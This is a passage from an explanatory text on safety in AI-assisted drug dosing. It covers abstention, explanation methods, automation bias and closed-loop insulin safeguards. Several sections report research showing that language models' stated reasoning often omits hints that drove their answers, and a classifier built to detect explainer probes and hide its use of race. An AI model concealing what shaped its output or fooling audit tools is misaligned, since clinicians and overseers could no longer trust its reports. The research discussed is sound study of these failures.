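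Suppose a model would recommend a harmful dose for 50 of 1,000 patients. The hospital passes on the most uncertain cases, and the standard protocol harms 6% of the patients it receives. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

| Cases passed on | Patients harmed by the model | Patients harmed by the protocol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 500 | 8 | 30 | 38 |

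Of these options, passing 200 cases to the protocol does the least harm. Passing on another 300 would spare 12 patients a harmful recommendation from the model, but the protocol would harm 18. The threshold should therefore be roughly where the model and the protocol do equally well. In practice, the protocol may do worse with uncertain cases than with others, because patients who are unusual for the model are often difficult for doctors too.

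Abstention also makes the model's own results look better. In this example, the rate of harm among patients who follow its recommendations falls from 5% to 2.5% (20 of 800), although the network hasn't changed. Developers should report how many cases the model abstained on and what happened to those patients.

Each declined case also takes staff time. If a pharmacist spends 15 minutes on each, 200 cases take 50 hours. The extra delay may fall mostly on groups with few records. The Parkinson's study included 526 White patients, 63 Black patients and 5 Asian patients. Five patients are too few to calculate a separate 90% interval for their group, so a system that required one would decline every Asian patient. These patients would avoid poorly supported doses but would get no benefit from the model.

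When the software declines to recommend a dose, someone has to take over quickly, because delaying an antibiotic in sepsis can be dangerous. A pharmacist can often base the first vancomycin dose on weight, since the peak blood level depends mainly on the volume through which the drug spreads, and then use measured blood levels to choose the next doses. It helps if the software shows why it declined, because the patient should be weighed again if the recorded weight is implausible, and may need a blood level measured if the networks disagree.

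These checks might never bring the constructed patient to the pharmacist's attention. If her record still contains yesterday's creatinine, every input may be in range, the networks may agree, and the predicted interval for her clearance may be 4.5 to 7.5 litres an hour when the true value is 2.5. Falling urine output could reveal the problem sooner, but only if staff measure it and either the model receives it or someone checks it before the next dose.

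In a closed loop, nobody may be available to take over immediately. Bagheri and colleagues require an insulin controller to "interrupt in a safe way" when it can't guarantee trustworthy control. An insulin pump could return to the patient's preset background rate and sound an alarm. Stopping insulin might be safe for a short time when glucose is low, but several hours without it can make someone with type 1 diabetes seriously ill.

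## What an explanation of the dose can and cannot show

The hypothetical patient's outdated creatinine can pass every check on her data because the value is normal. An explanation of the dose might reveal the problem. If the software shows that the network recommended 1,500 mg every 12 hours partly because her creatinine was normal, a pharmacist who has noticed her falling urine output has reason to question that value.

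Most explanations of a neural network's dose are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the network has recommended the dose. The common methods calculate different things, so a clinician needs to know what each one shows.

### Dividing the dose among the inputs

An importance ranking lists the inputs that contributed most to the dose. Many rankings use Shapley values, which come from game theory. In a dosing model, they divide the difference between this patient's dose and a reference patient's dose among the inputs.

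Suppose a network uses only weight and clearance. The reference patient weighs 60 kg and has a clearance of 6 litres an hour. The constructed patient weighs 75 kg, and her clearance has fallen to 3. The software runs the network on all four combinations:

| Weight (kg) | Clearance (L/h) | Recommended daily dose (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 2,400 |
| 75 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 60 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 75 | 3 | 1,500 |

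The effect of weight depends on which input changes first. Raising the weight adds 600 mg if clearance is still 6, but only 300 mg if it has already fallen to 3. The Shapley value is the average of the two, +450 mg. Lowering clearance subtracts 1,500 mg if the weight has already been raised and 1,200 mg if it hasn't, so its Shapley value is −1,350 mg. The two values add up to −900 mg, the difference between the two patients' doses. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations (2²⁰), so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

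Such a ranking can reveal a serious fault, such as a network that ignores clearance. If a network gave everyone 40 mg per kilogram a day, the constructed patient would get 3,000 mg, and the Shapley value for clearance would be zero. But that zero is informative only because the reference patient has a different clearance. If the reference patient's clearance were also 3, the value would be zero even for the network in the table, which adjusts for clearance correctly.

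A ranking can also look right when the dose is wrong. Suppose another network lowers the dose by only 5% when clearance halves, and so recommends 2,850 mg a day for the constructed patient. The Shapley values are +585 mg for weight and −135 mg for clearance. Both have the correct sign, although the dose is almost twice what she needs. A clinician who sees only a list of inputs with arrows pointing up or down can't detect the error.

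### Stand-in models and similar patients

Another approach is to imitate the network with a simple formula that holds only for patients similar to this one. LIME, a well-known method, makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the network on each, and fits a formula to the resulting doses, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows how the recommended dose would change if the patient were slightly different.

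Someone has to decide how close the copies should be. Suppose a network halves the daily dose from 3,000 to 1,500 mg when creatinine clearance falls below 65 mL a minute, and a patient's value is 70. A formula based on copies between 67 and 73 shows no effect of kidney function. A straight line fitted to copies spread evenly from 40 to 100 shows the dose falling by about 360 mg for every drop of 10 mL a minute in clearance. Neither shows that the dose halves just below the patient's current value.

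Software can also search the training data for similar patients, or for the records that most influenced the network, and show what doses those patients received and how they fared. The insulin calculator ABC4D uses past meals to adjust the dose. With a neural network, the search is usually a separate calculation, so the patients it finds may have had little to do with the recommendation.

The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. If it relies mostly on age, weight and temperature, it may find three patients who did well on 1,500 mg because their kidneys were healthy. Even then, the pharmacist could see how those patients differed from the example patient if the display included their creatinine and urine output.

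### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can write a reason for a dose in ordinary prose. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a system in which a policy chooses the treatment. The software then retrieves relevant passages from a medical knowledge base on sepsis, and a language model writes a rationale from the patient's condition, the chosen treatment and those passages. If the policy had chosen a harmful dose, the language model would get the same kind of request and might still write a rationale supporting it.

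In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) also add the explanation after the decision. One language model proposes treatments, a numerical model picks the one with the best estimated long-term result, and another language model writes the explanation. They present this order as a safeguard because the explanation can't influence the dose. They claim only that the explanation sets out the evidence shown, not that it reconstructs the calculation. A clinician can check whether the blood pressure it mentions was low, but can't learn from it why the numerical model rated this dose above the others.

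*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a language model trained to copy an insulin policy that was itself trained by reinforcement learning. The model gives a readable rationale with its decisions, and in simulated patients it had fewer catastrophic failures than the original policy. Separate, fixed safety rules check every dose before it reaches the pump. The original policy chose doses without writing reasons, so the model's rationales can't be a record of how that policy chose them.

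### When the explanation and the network disagree

Explanations can fail to match the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. This should have completely changed any explanation of what the networks had learned, but some popular methods produced almost the same pictures as before.

LIME and SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, both explain a model by feeding it altered records. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier that used race to make decisions about real people but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an altered record. The explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. Nobody would build a dosing model this way by accident, but altered records can describe patients who couldn't exist, and a network's doses for them may reveal little about its doses for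 real patients.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for sufficiently flexible models, Shapley values and similar methods can be no better than guessing for predicting whether a small change in an input would raise or lower the output. A pharmacist can find this out by changing the input and running the network again, as in a plausibility test.

A recent insulin study shows how an explanation can become more convincing without becoming more accurate about the network. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) first applied two standard explanation methods to a network that predicts insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. SHAP showed no significant relation between a patient's age and the effect it calculated for age on the dose. Integrated gradients, which adds up the network's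 sensitivity to each input between a reference record and the patient's own, showed no significant relation for kidney function either. He and colleagues treated both results as faults in the explanations because they conflicted with medical knowledge.

The team then used a version of Shapley values that also covers pairs of inputs, and asked three specialists to review the results. When an explanation conflicted with medical knowledge, the team added a constraint to the explanation method. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 to 3 units, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason to give less insulin. After the team added a constraint, it became a reason to give more.

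With all the constraints in place, specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the network or its doses. If the network did lower the insulin because that patient's glucose was rising, the original explanation exposed a dangerous fault and the corrected one hid it. This is plausible, since several glucose networks have learned the effect of insulin backwards. Changing the two readings and running the network again would have shown which explanation was right.

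### Testing a language model's stated reasons

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review tests of the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer. In one test, researchers put a hint about the answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can exaggerate how much the written reasoning omits what influenced the answer, but consider any notable amount of such omission dangerous. They also found that 14 of 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model had computed.

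In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model answered and quoted the parts of the question that supported its reasoning. The team then blanked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

When the team added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74 to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. A dosing system could fail in the same way. If an old note in the constructed patient's record gives her usual dose as 1,500 mg, a language model might copy that dose and then justify it by her weight and the severity of her infection, without mentioning the note.

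*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar removal test on six models, most of them small, with 150 questions. Removing a medical concept that the model had cited changed the answer in 23.3% of cases. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. The paper attributes this to shortcuts that the models later justify in plausible medical language.

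Overlapping clues may explain some of these results. If a patient's creatinine has doubled and her urine output has halved, either fact is enough to justify a lower vancomycin dose, so removing one won't change the recommendation, even if the model used both. Easy questions may contain more of these clues, which would also explain why correct answers scored lower. A better test would remove the clues together as well as separately. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can't detect such combinations.

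Bolla and colleagues also compared answers across ten runs of each question. The models gave consistent answers in 73 to 96% of runs, but the lists of concepts cited in any two runs overlapped by only 3 to 14% on average. Overlapping clues don't fully explain this inconsistency, though different wording may account for part of it. If a model's explanation for the same dose and the same record cites the patient's weight in one run and her infection in the next, a clinician can't treat either reason as complete.

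None of these experiments had a model recommend a dose, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that medicine still lacks tests of this kind for free-text answers about patients followed over time, a task closer to dosing. It also argues that reading a model's reasons can never be enough, because a reason can be complete and medically correct even if it didn't produce the answer.

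### What doctors do with an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis, using records on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients drawn from a set of 24. The doctors always saw the medical data, and for some patients they also saw the doses other doctors had given, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the team could measure how far the extra information shifted the doses.

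| Information added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid (mL/h) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The doses doctors chose shifted by a statistically significant amount when they saw the AI dose, with or without an explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. The explanation therefore added no measurable influence. The study can't show whether any of the shifts were improvements, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients. On average, doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained recommendations more closely.

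The explanation was also weak. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups, and the explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to their group's average. This shows why the patient fits the group, but not why the group's dose is right. A normal temperature might be close to the average in hundreds of groups, so it could rank first while having almost no effect on the dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

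The same team used a more realistic setting in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in six simulated cases of sepsis. In each case they chose doses, saw an invented AI recommendation, and could then revise them. Four of the recommendations were safe and two were deliberately extreme. A large screen showed each recommendation with four explanations: how much better the AI rated this dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential past patients.

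The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommended dose was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the dose itself. The doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min and from the safe ones by 0.04. For fluids, the average differences were similar, at 155 mL an hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones.

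These results don't show that good explanations are useless against bad doses. In each case, the team used the same four explanations for safe and unsafe doses, so the explanations contained no clue about whether the dose was safe. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for many doctors to recognise without help. A dose twice what the patient needs but still within the usual range would be a harder test.

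He and colleagues found signs of a benefit in a study with eight clinicians and 40 insulin cases. They measured accuracy as the average difference from a dose chosen by three specialists.

| Help given | Difference from specialists' dose (units) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation's extra effect on accuracy could have been due to chance. Among the more experienced clinicians, the explanation raised confidence significantly but accuracy only slightly. All eight clinicians worked through the same cases under each condition, with the conditions in the same order and at least a week apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

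In ten cases, the team secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones made by shuffling inputs and effects. The benefit shrank and sometimes became a harm, especially for junior doctors. A senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that junior staff needed explanations most. They may also be the least able to recognise a bad one. A senior doctor in the same study said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink their own view, which is helpful if the recommended dose is right but dangerous if it is wrong.

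### Whether to use a readable model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A ranking of inputs might show that creatinine mattered, but the clinician still has to guess whether the network used it sensibly, and people tend to assume that it did. They recommended testing the model thoroughly as a more direct way to establish that it works. Zhao similarly warns that an explanation's plausibility is no evidence that it describes the real cause of a recommendation.

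The case for explanations is stronger during development, when an explanation only has to suggest what to test. Suppose explanations for 1,000 patients rank the inputs by their influence on the dose, and a missing glucose reading is often near the top. Developers can delete glucose readings from other records and see whether the doses change. If they don't, the developers have lost a few hours of work. At the bedside, a false explanation can persuade a clinician to give a harmful dose, and the clinician rarely has time to test the explanation first.

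Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should make models for high-stakes decisions readable from the start. An explanation that matched the network for every patient could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong for some patients, and the clinician can't tell which. She also disputed the assumption that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age, weight and creatinine, as most dosing data do.

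Dosing research partly supports her view. In the comparisons that Iancu and colleagues reviewed, neural networks seldom performed best, although some of the methods that outperformed them combined many decision trees and are also hard to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' glucose forecasts, the most accurate network usually got the direction of insulin's effect wrong. The physiological equations never did, though their error was about a fifth higher.

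Neither comparison measures how many patients would get a better dose. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, a review of drugs with narrow therapeutic windows, found that most studies measured the accuracy of predictions rather than patients' outcomes. It concludes that any benefit of AI over existing pharmacokinetic methods remains unclear.

The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model also depends on whether anyone reads it. Suppose a network brings 65 of 100 patients into the target range and a readable formula brings 60. If pharmacists could correct 10 of the formula's 40 misses but only 3 of the network's 35, the formula would do slightly better, with 70 patients in range against 68. If they had no time to check either, the network would have five more patients in range. An independent calculation of exposure narrows the formula's advantage, because pharmacists can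 use it to catch the network's mistakes too.

Developers can also make only the final step readable. The network could estimate the patient's clearance, and an ordinary formula could multiply it by the target exposure to get the daily dose. For the constructed patient, the screen would show a clearance of 6 litres an hour, a target of 500 mg·h/L and a dose of 3,000 mg. The pharmacist still couldn't see how the network arrived at 6. But if two blood levels gave a clearance of 2.5, the pharmacist could enter that instead, and the formula would give a dose of 1,250 mg a day.

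## Review by clinicians, and safeguards when nobody reviews each dose

A pharmacist can correct the constructed patient's clearance only if someone reviews the dose before a nurse gives it. Hospitals often rely on this review as the last safeguard, but it catches some kinds of error much better than others. In a closed loop, nobody reviews each dose, so engineers have to build other safeguards into the device.

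### What a reviewer can notice

Clinicians easily notice a dose that would be absurd for any patient. They may also know facts missing from the record, such as that the patient spent the week before she came in taking ibuprofen, which can strain the kidneys. They also know the plan of care. If the team has just decided to switch her to another antibiotic, a new vancomycin dose makes no sense, even if the network calculated it correctly.

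A moderate error inside the usual range is much harder to spot. The constructed patient's 1,500 mg, for example, is an ordinary dose for her weight. Doctors also disagree about doses. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, found that doctors given the same information about the same simulated patient chose widely varying doses of fluid and vasopressor. A network's mistake can easily fall within that variation and look like another doctor's opinion.

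### An order of checks at the bedside

A fixed routine makes moderate errors easier to find, because it sends the reviewer to the data before the dose. One reasonable order is:

1. Confirm the patient, the drug, the units and the time of each measurement.
2. Ask what the model doesn't know, such as recent fluid losses or drugs taken at home.
3. Work out a dose independently, or look up the standard protocol's dose.
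4. Compare the recommendation with that dose, with the previous dose and with the hospital's limits.
5. Recalculate the exposure if the drug has a usable formula.
6. Check that the dose fits the plan of care and the patient's other drugs.
7. Accept the dose, change it or ask a senior colleague, and record the reason for any change.
8. Decide what to measure next, when to measure it, and which result would change the dose.

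The reviewer checks the inputs first because most later checks use them. In the constructed patient's case, this step might be enough, because the pharmacist would see that her creatinine was 22 hours old and order a new test. A reviewer who began with the dose would find 1,500 mg unremarkable and might stop there. If there is time for only two steps, the first and the last are probably the best choice, since a planned blood level can reveal errors the reviewer missed.

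### Doctors faced with deliberately unsafe doses

Festor and colleagues measured how often doctors catch bad advice in the same mannequin experiment that produced the eye-tracking results. The experiment included 38 doctors, 19 of whom provided the eye-tracking results. At the end of each of the six cases, all the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

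The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, because the team assumed that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose. That is plausible but not certain, since the senior doctors in the experiment also stopped only 83% of the unsafe doses themselves. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%).

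Each doctor saw two unsafe cases. In one of them, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors stuck to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe dose but were persuaded to let it through.

The experiment probably overestimates how well doctors would do on a ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and when Nagendran and colleagues first tried the cases on other doctors, the ratings of safe and unsafe agreed 93% of the time. The participants had no time pressure and no other patients. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be of a product their hospital had bought.

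A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in any system a hospital would use. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors stop doses at the same rates as in the experiment. They would stop about 17 of the unsafe doses and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about 1 in 18 of the stopped doses would be unsafe. Stopping a safe dose does little harm if the doctor's own dose is as good, but if the model's doses are better on average, patients lose some of that benefit. Doctors would also find that most of their objections were unnecessary, and might object less often.

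### When reviewers follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

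*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI predictions affect treatment decisions by asking 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real records. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own standard treatment. When the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians who saw it chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. Those who saw the wrong prediction gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

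Another group of clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians missed needed treatment significantly more often than without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although the instructions told them not to. A hospital that lets a dosing model abstain therefore can't assume that doctors will decide as they would without the model. The experiment also made abstention look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide.

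Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports much less automation bias, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent there but seemed to make the resulting errors worse, although there were few such cases.

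These percentages come from different tasks and use different definitions, so none of them is an estimate for dosing. Pharmacists can also sometimes check a dose by recalculating the exposure, while radiologists have no formula for checking a shadow on a mammogram.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice a bad model when they can see how patients fare. It used 105 physicians and an invented disease. An AI had labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or slightly sensitive to a drug. The labels meant nothing, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw the result.

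The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. The treatment rates may explain why they didn't learn this from the evidence. A typical physician treated about 27 of 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, which left only 3 untreated, too few for a useful comparison. In another experiment, the physicians failed to realise that the drug had no effect. Real doctors know more about their patients than a label, but they rarely see outcomes so quickly or clearly.

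Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still performs better than they do. For example, a pharmacist who remembers one bad vancomycin recommendation may reject many later ones that are good.

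A hospital can measure both tendencies by adding wrong doses to a training copy of its software and counting how many the staff catch. The test should include doses that are wrong by a factor of 1.5 or 2 but still within the usual range, because a reviewer who catches only tenfold errors adds little protection beyond a hard limit.

### Reviewing treatment for real patients

Doctors may judge advice differently when a patient will receive the treatment. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) studied this in radiotherapy for prostate cancer, where a plan sets how much radiation reaches the tumour and the organs around it. The study's system was a random forest, not a neural network. It found the most similar of 99 earlier patients and adapted their plans, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer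 treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a press release from UHN, the hospital network that ran the study.

Doctors compared a machine's plan with a specialist's plan for each of 100 patients, without knowing which was which. Fifty patients had already finished treatment, so the choice did not affect their care. The other 50 were about to start and received the plan the doctor chose.

| | Treatment already finished | Treatment about to start |
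|---|---|---|
| Machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine's plan preferred | 83% | 61% |

Ridley reports in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* that the researchers attributed the fall mainly to a change in how the treating doctors perceived the machine's plans. The doctors didn't know which plan was the machine's, so general distrust of AI is a weak explanation unless they could recognise its plans. They may have looked harder, or given more weight to small risks, when a person was going to receive the radiation. Either way, results from written cases and mannequins may not predict what reviewers do on a ward.

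Despite the lower preference, the hospital went on to use the machine's plans for most of its prostate patients. The software took about six months to build, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years.

### How to present the dose

The simplest display shows the model's dose straight away. This saves time, which matters when a patient's blood pressure is falling, and gives an inexperienced doctor a starting point. But *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were noticeably more likely to defer to it, especially when they also saw a language model's explanation first.

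A clear recommendation can help even when it is often wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 physicians used an AI system's advice on six difficult cases. In earlier records, the system had done better than the original doctors overall but significantly worse in complex cases. Following its advice every time would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw plain recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, while those who saw less prescriptive advice did so in 42.9%. The researchers think the poor advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

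A hospital can also hide the model's dose until the clinician has entered one, as Festor and colleagues did. The clinician then has to think about the patient, and the hospital gets a record of what the clinician would have done without the model. It can use that record to calculate how often the model improved a dose and how often it made one worse. Doctors in that study still changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the model's dose. The main drawback is the time this takes, about 33 hours for 1,000 doses at two minutes each, and busy staff may start entering careless guesses just to see the model's answer.

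The software can also let the clinician prescribe as usual and show a message only if the model's dose differs from the clinician's by more than, say, 25%. This causes the fewest interruptions, which matters because clinicians often dismiss dose alerts. But it gives no protection when the clinician and the model make the same mistake, such as relying on yesterday's creatinine.

Having clinicians enter their own dose before seeing the model's is worth the time for a first dose, a patient unlike those in the training data, or an irreversible treatment. Flagging disagreements suits routine repeat doses. Showing the model's dose first is easiest to justify when a randomised trial has shown that patients do better that way. With any of these displays, changing the dose should take no more clicks than accepting it. Adding an explanation is a lower priority, because it had no measurable extra influence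 on doctors' doses in the sepsis experiments.

### Safeguards in a closed loop

An insulin pump can make hundreds of decisions a day, too many for anyone to review. Low glucose also impairs the user's judgement when checking matters most. Engineers therefore surround the network with simpler programs, each of which checks a different step between the sensor and the pump.

The first program checks the sensor. It rejects a glucose reading that is too old, outside the sensor's working range or too far from the previous one. A drop from 72 to 43 mg/dL in five minutes, like the one in Kushner and colleagues' data, would fail the last test. The response should depend on which mistake is more dangerous, so a doubtful low reading is enough to pause insulin and request a finger-prick test, but a doubtful high reading should never be a reason to give more insulin.

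These tests miss a sensor that is consistently wrong. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors were giving falsely low readings, and said it had reports of seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. If a sensor reads 70 when true glucose is 200, a closed loop will hold back insulin the person needs. The readings may be recent, in range and smooth, so only a separate measurement can expose the error.

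A separate program, called an independent monitor, checks the network's proposed dose and can reduce or block it but can't increase it. Suppose a user's glucose is 150 mg/dL, 1.5 units of earlier insulin are still active, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. If she doesn't eat, it will fall to 150 − 1.5 × 50 = 75 mg/dL. If the network proposes another 0.5 units, the monitor calculates a final value of 50 mg/dL and blocks the dose. An engineer can read and test this rule in full. But only the monitor's calculation is independent, so if it uses the same faulty sensor as the network, both will be wrong.

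Delivery limits come after the monitor and cap the total amount delivered over time. Suppose the same user needs 1.2 units an hour between meals, and a faulty network requests 0.5 units every five minutes. Each request might pass a single-dose limit, but together they come to 6 units an hour. The extra 4.8 units are enough to lower her glucose by 240 mg/dL. An hourly limit of 2 units cuts the excess to 0.8 units and the fall to 40 mg/dL. Three hours at that limit would still lower her glucose by 120 mg/dL, so the pump should sound an alarm if it keeps reaching the limit.

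Meals make the limit hard to set. If a user needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, a meal with 60 grams calls for 6 units, which a 2-unit limit would block. A limit high enough for meals would also allow 6 units when the system wrongly detects a meal. One solution is to raise the limit only when the user confirms that she is eating. This brings back some of the work that automation was meant to remove, but it gives the system information that its sensor can't provide.

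Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports a trial of the MiniMed Vivera insulin algorithm in which 24 adults spent 82.3% of the time in the target glucose range when they announced their meals and 73.8% when they didn't. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%, so leaving out the announcements led mostly to high glucose rather than dangerous lows. The participants began with well-controlled diabetes, and other users may not do as well.

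Clinicians can also loosen the limits. Bellini describes clinicians who raise the maximum background rate on twiist, another automated system, so that it corrects high glucose faster. This also allows a wrong dose to be larger. In a 13-week trial of twiist in 307 adults with type 2 diabetes, nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but by the rule of three the true risk over such a period could still be about 1%.

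The last safeguard is a fallback to a background insulin rate that a clinician set in advance. The pump stops using the network and switches to this rate if valid readings stop for 20 minutes, the monitor blocks several doses in a row, or the network's program freezes. Before switching, the pump should account for insulin still active from earlier doses. If the network has just given 3 units too many, even the normal background rate adds to the overdose, so the pump should wait before resuming it.

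An insulin pump that has lost power cannot fall back to a preset rate, whatever limits or monitors it contains. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump because the app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The dosing algorithm was not a neural network and was not at fault, but users of any automated insulin pump need a spare insulin pen and instructions for using it in case the pump loses power.

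### Measuring early enough to correct an error

A wrong dose does less damage if someone can measure its effect and correct it before the patient comes to harm. This works best when the dose changes in small steps, the effect appears quickly and the drug wears off quickly. Treatments differ greatly in the last two respects:

| Treatment | When the effect shows | What staff can do about an overdose |
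|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline | Within minutes, in blood pressure | Lower the rate; the effect fades in minutes |
| Rapid-acting insulin | Within an hour or so, in glucose | Give sugar or glucagon, though the insulin acts for hours |
| Heparin | Within hours, in clotting time | Stop the infusion or give an antidote |
| Warfarin | Over several days, in clotting tests | Give vitamin K, or clotting factors in an emergency |
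| Epoetin | Over weeks, in haemoglobin | Stop the drug, but the extra red cells last for weeks |
| Radiotherapy | Over weeks to years, in side effects | Treat the damage; nobody can remove the radiation |

With noradrenaline, a nurse can raise the rate slightly, watch the blood pressure for five minutes and reverse the change if the pressure rises too far. A poor recommendation then does little harm, provided the system doesn't jump to a high rate in one step. With epoetin, a patient may receive several wrong doses before the monthly blood test, and with radiotherapy almost all the checking has to happen before treatment. Staff can reverse heparin within minutes, but the antidote can't undo damage from a brain bleed that the drug has already caused.

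Raising a dose in small steps can harm a patient who needs a large dose at once. Someone in severe shock can't wait for ten cautious increases in noradrenaline, and a low first dose of an antibiotic in sepsis may delay effective treatment in a way that later doses can't make up for.

As a compromise, the hospital could set the software to release only the first dose of vancomycin and hold the second for a few hours, until two blood levels have shown how fast the patient is clearing the drug. Suppose the constructed patient hasn't had vancomycin before, her clearance is 2.5 litres an hour and the network recommends its usual 1,500 mg every 12 hours. The first dose alone is safe, because it gives her an exposure of about 410 mg·h/L over the first 24 hours, which is within the target range. If the nurse keeps to the schedule, her exposure on the second day rises to an unsafe level of about 1,030.

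## What regulators ask for before and after approval

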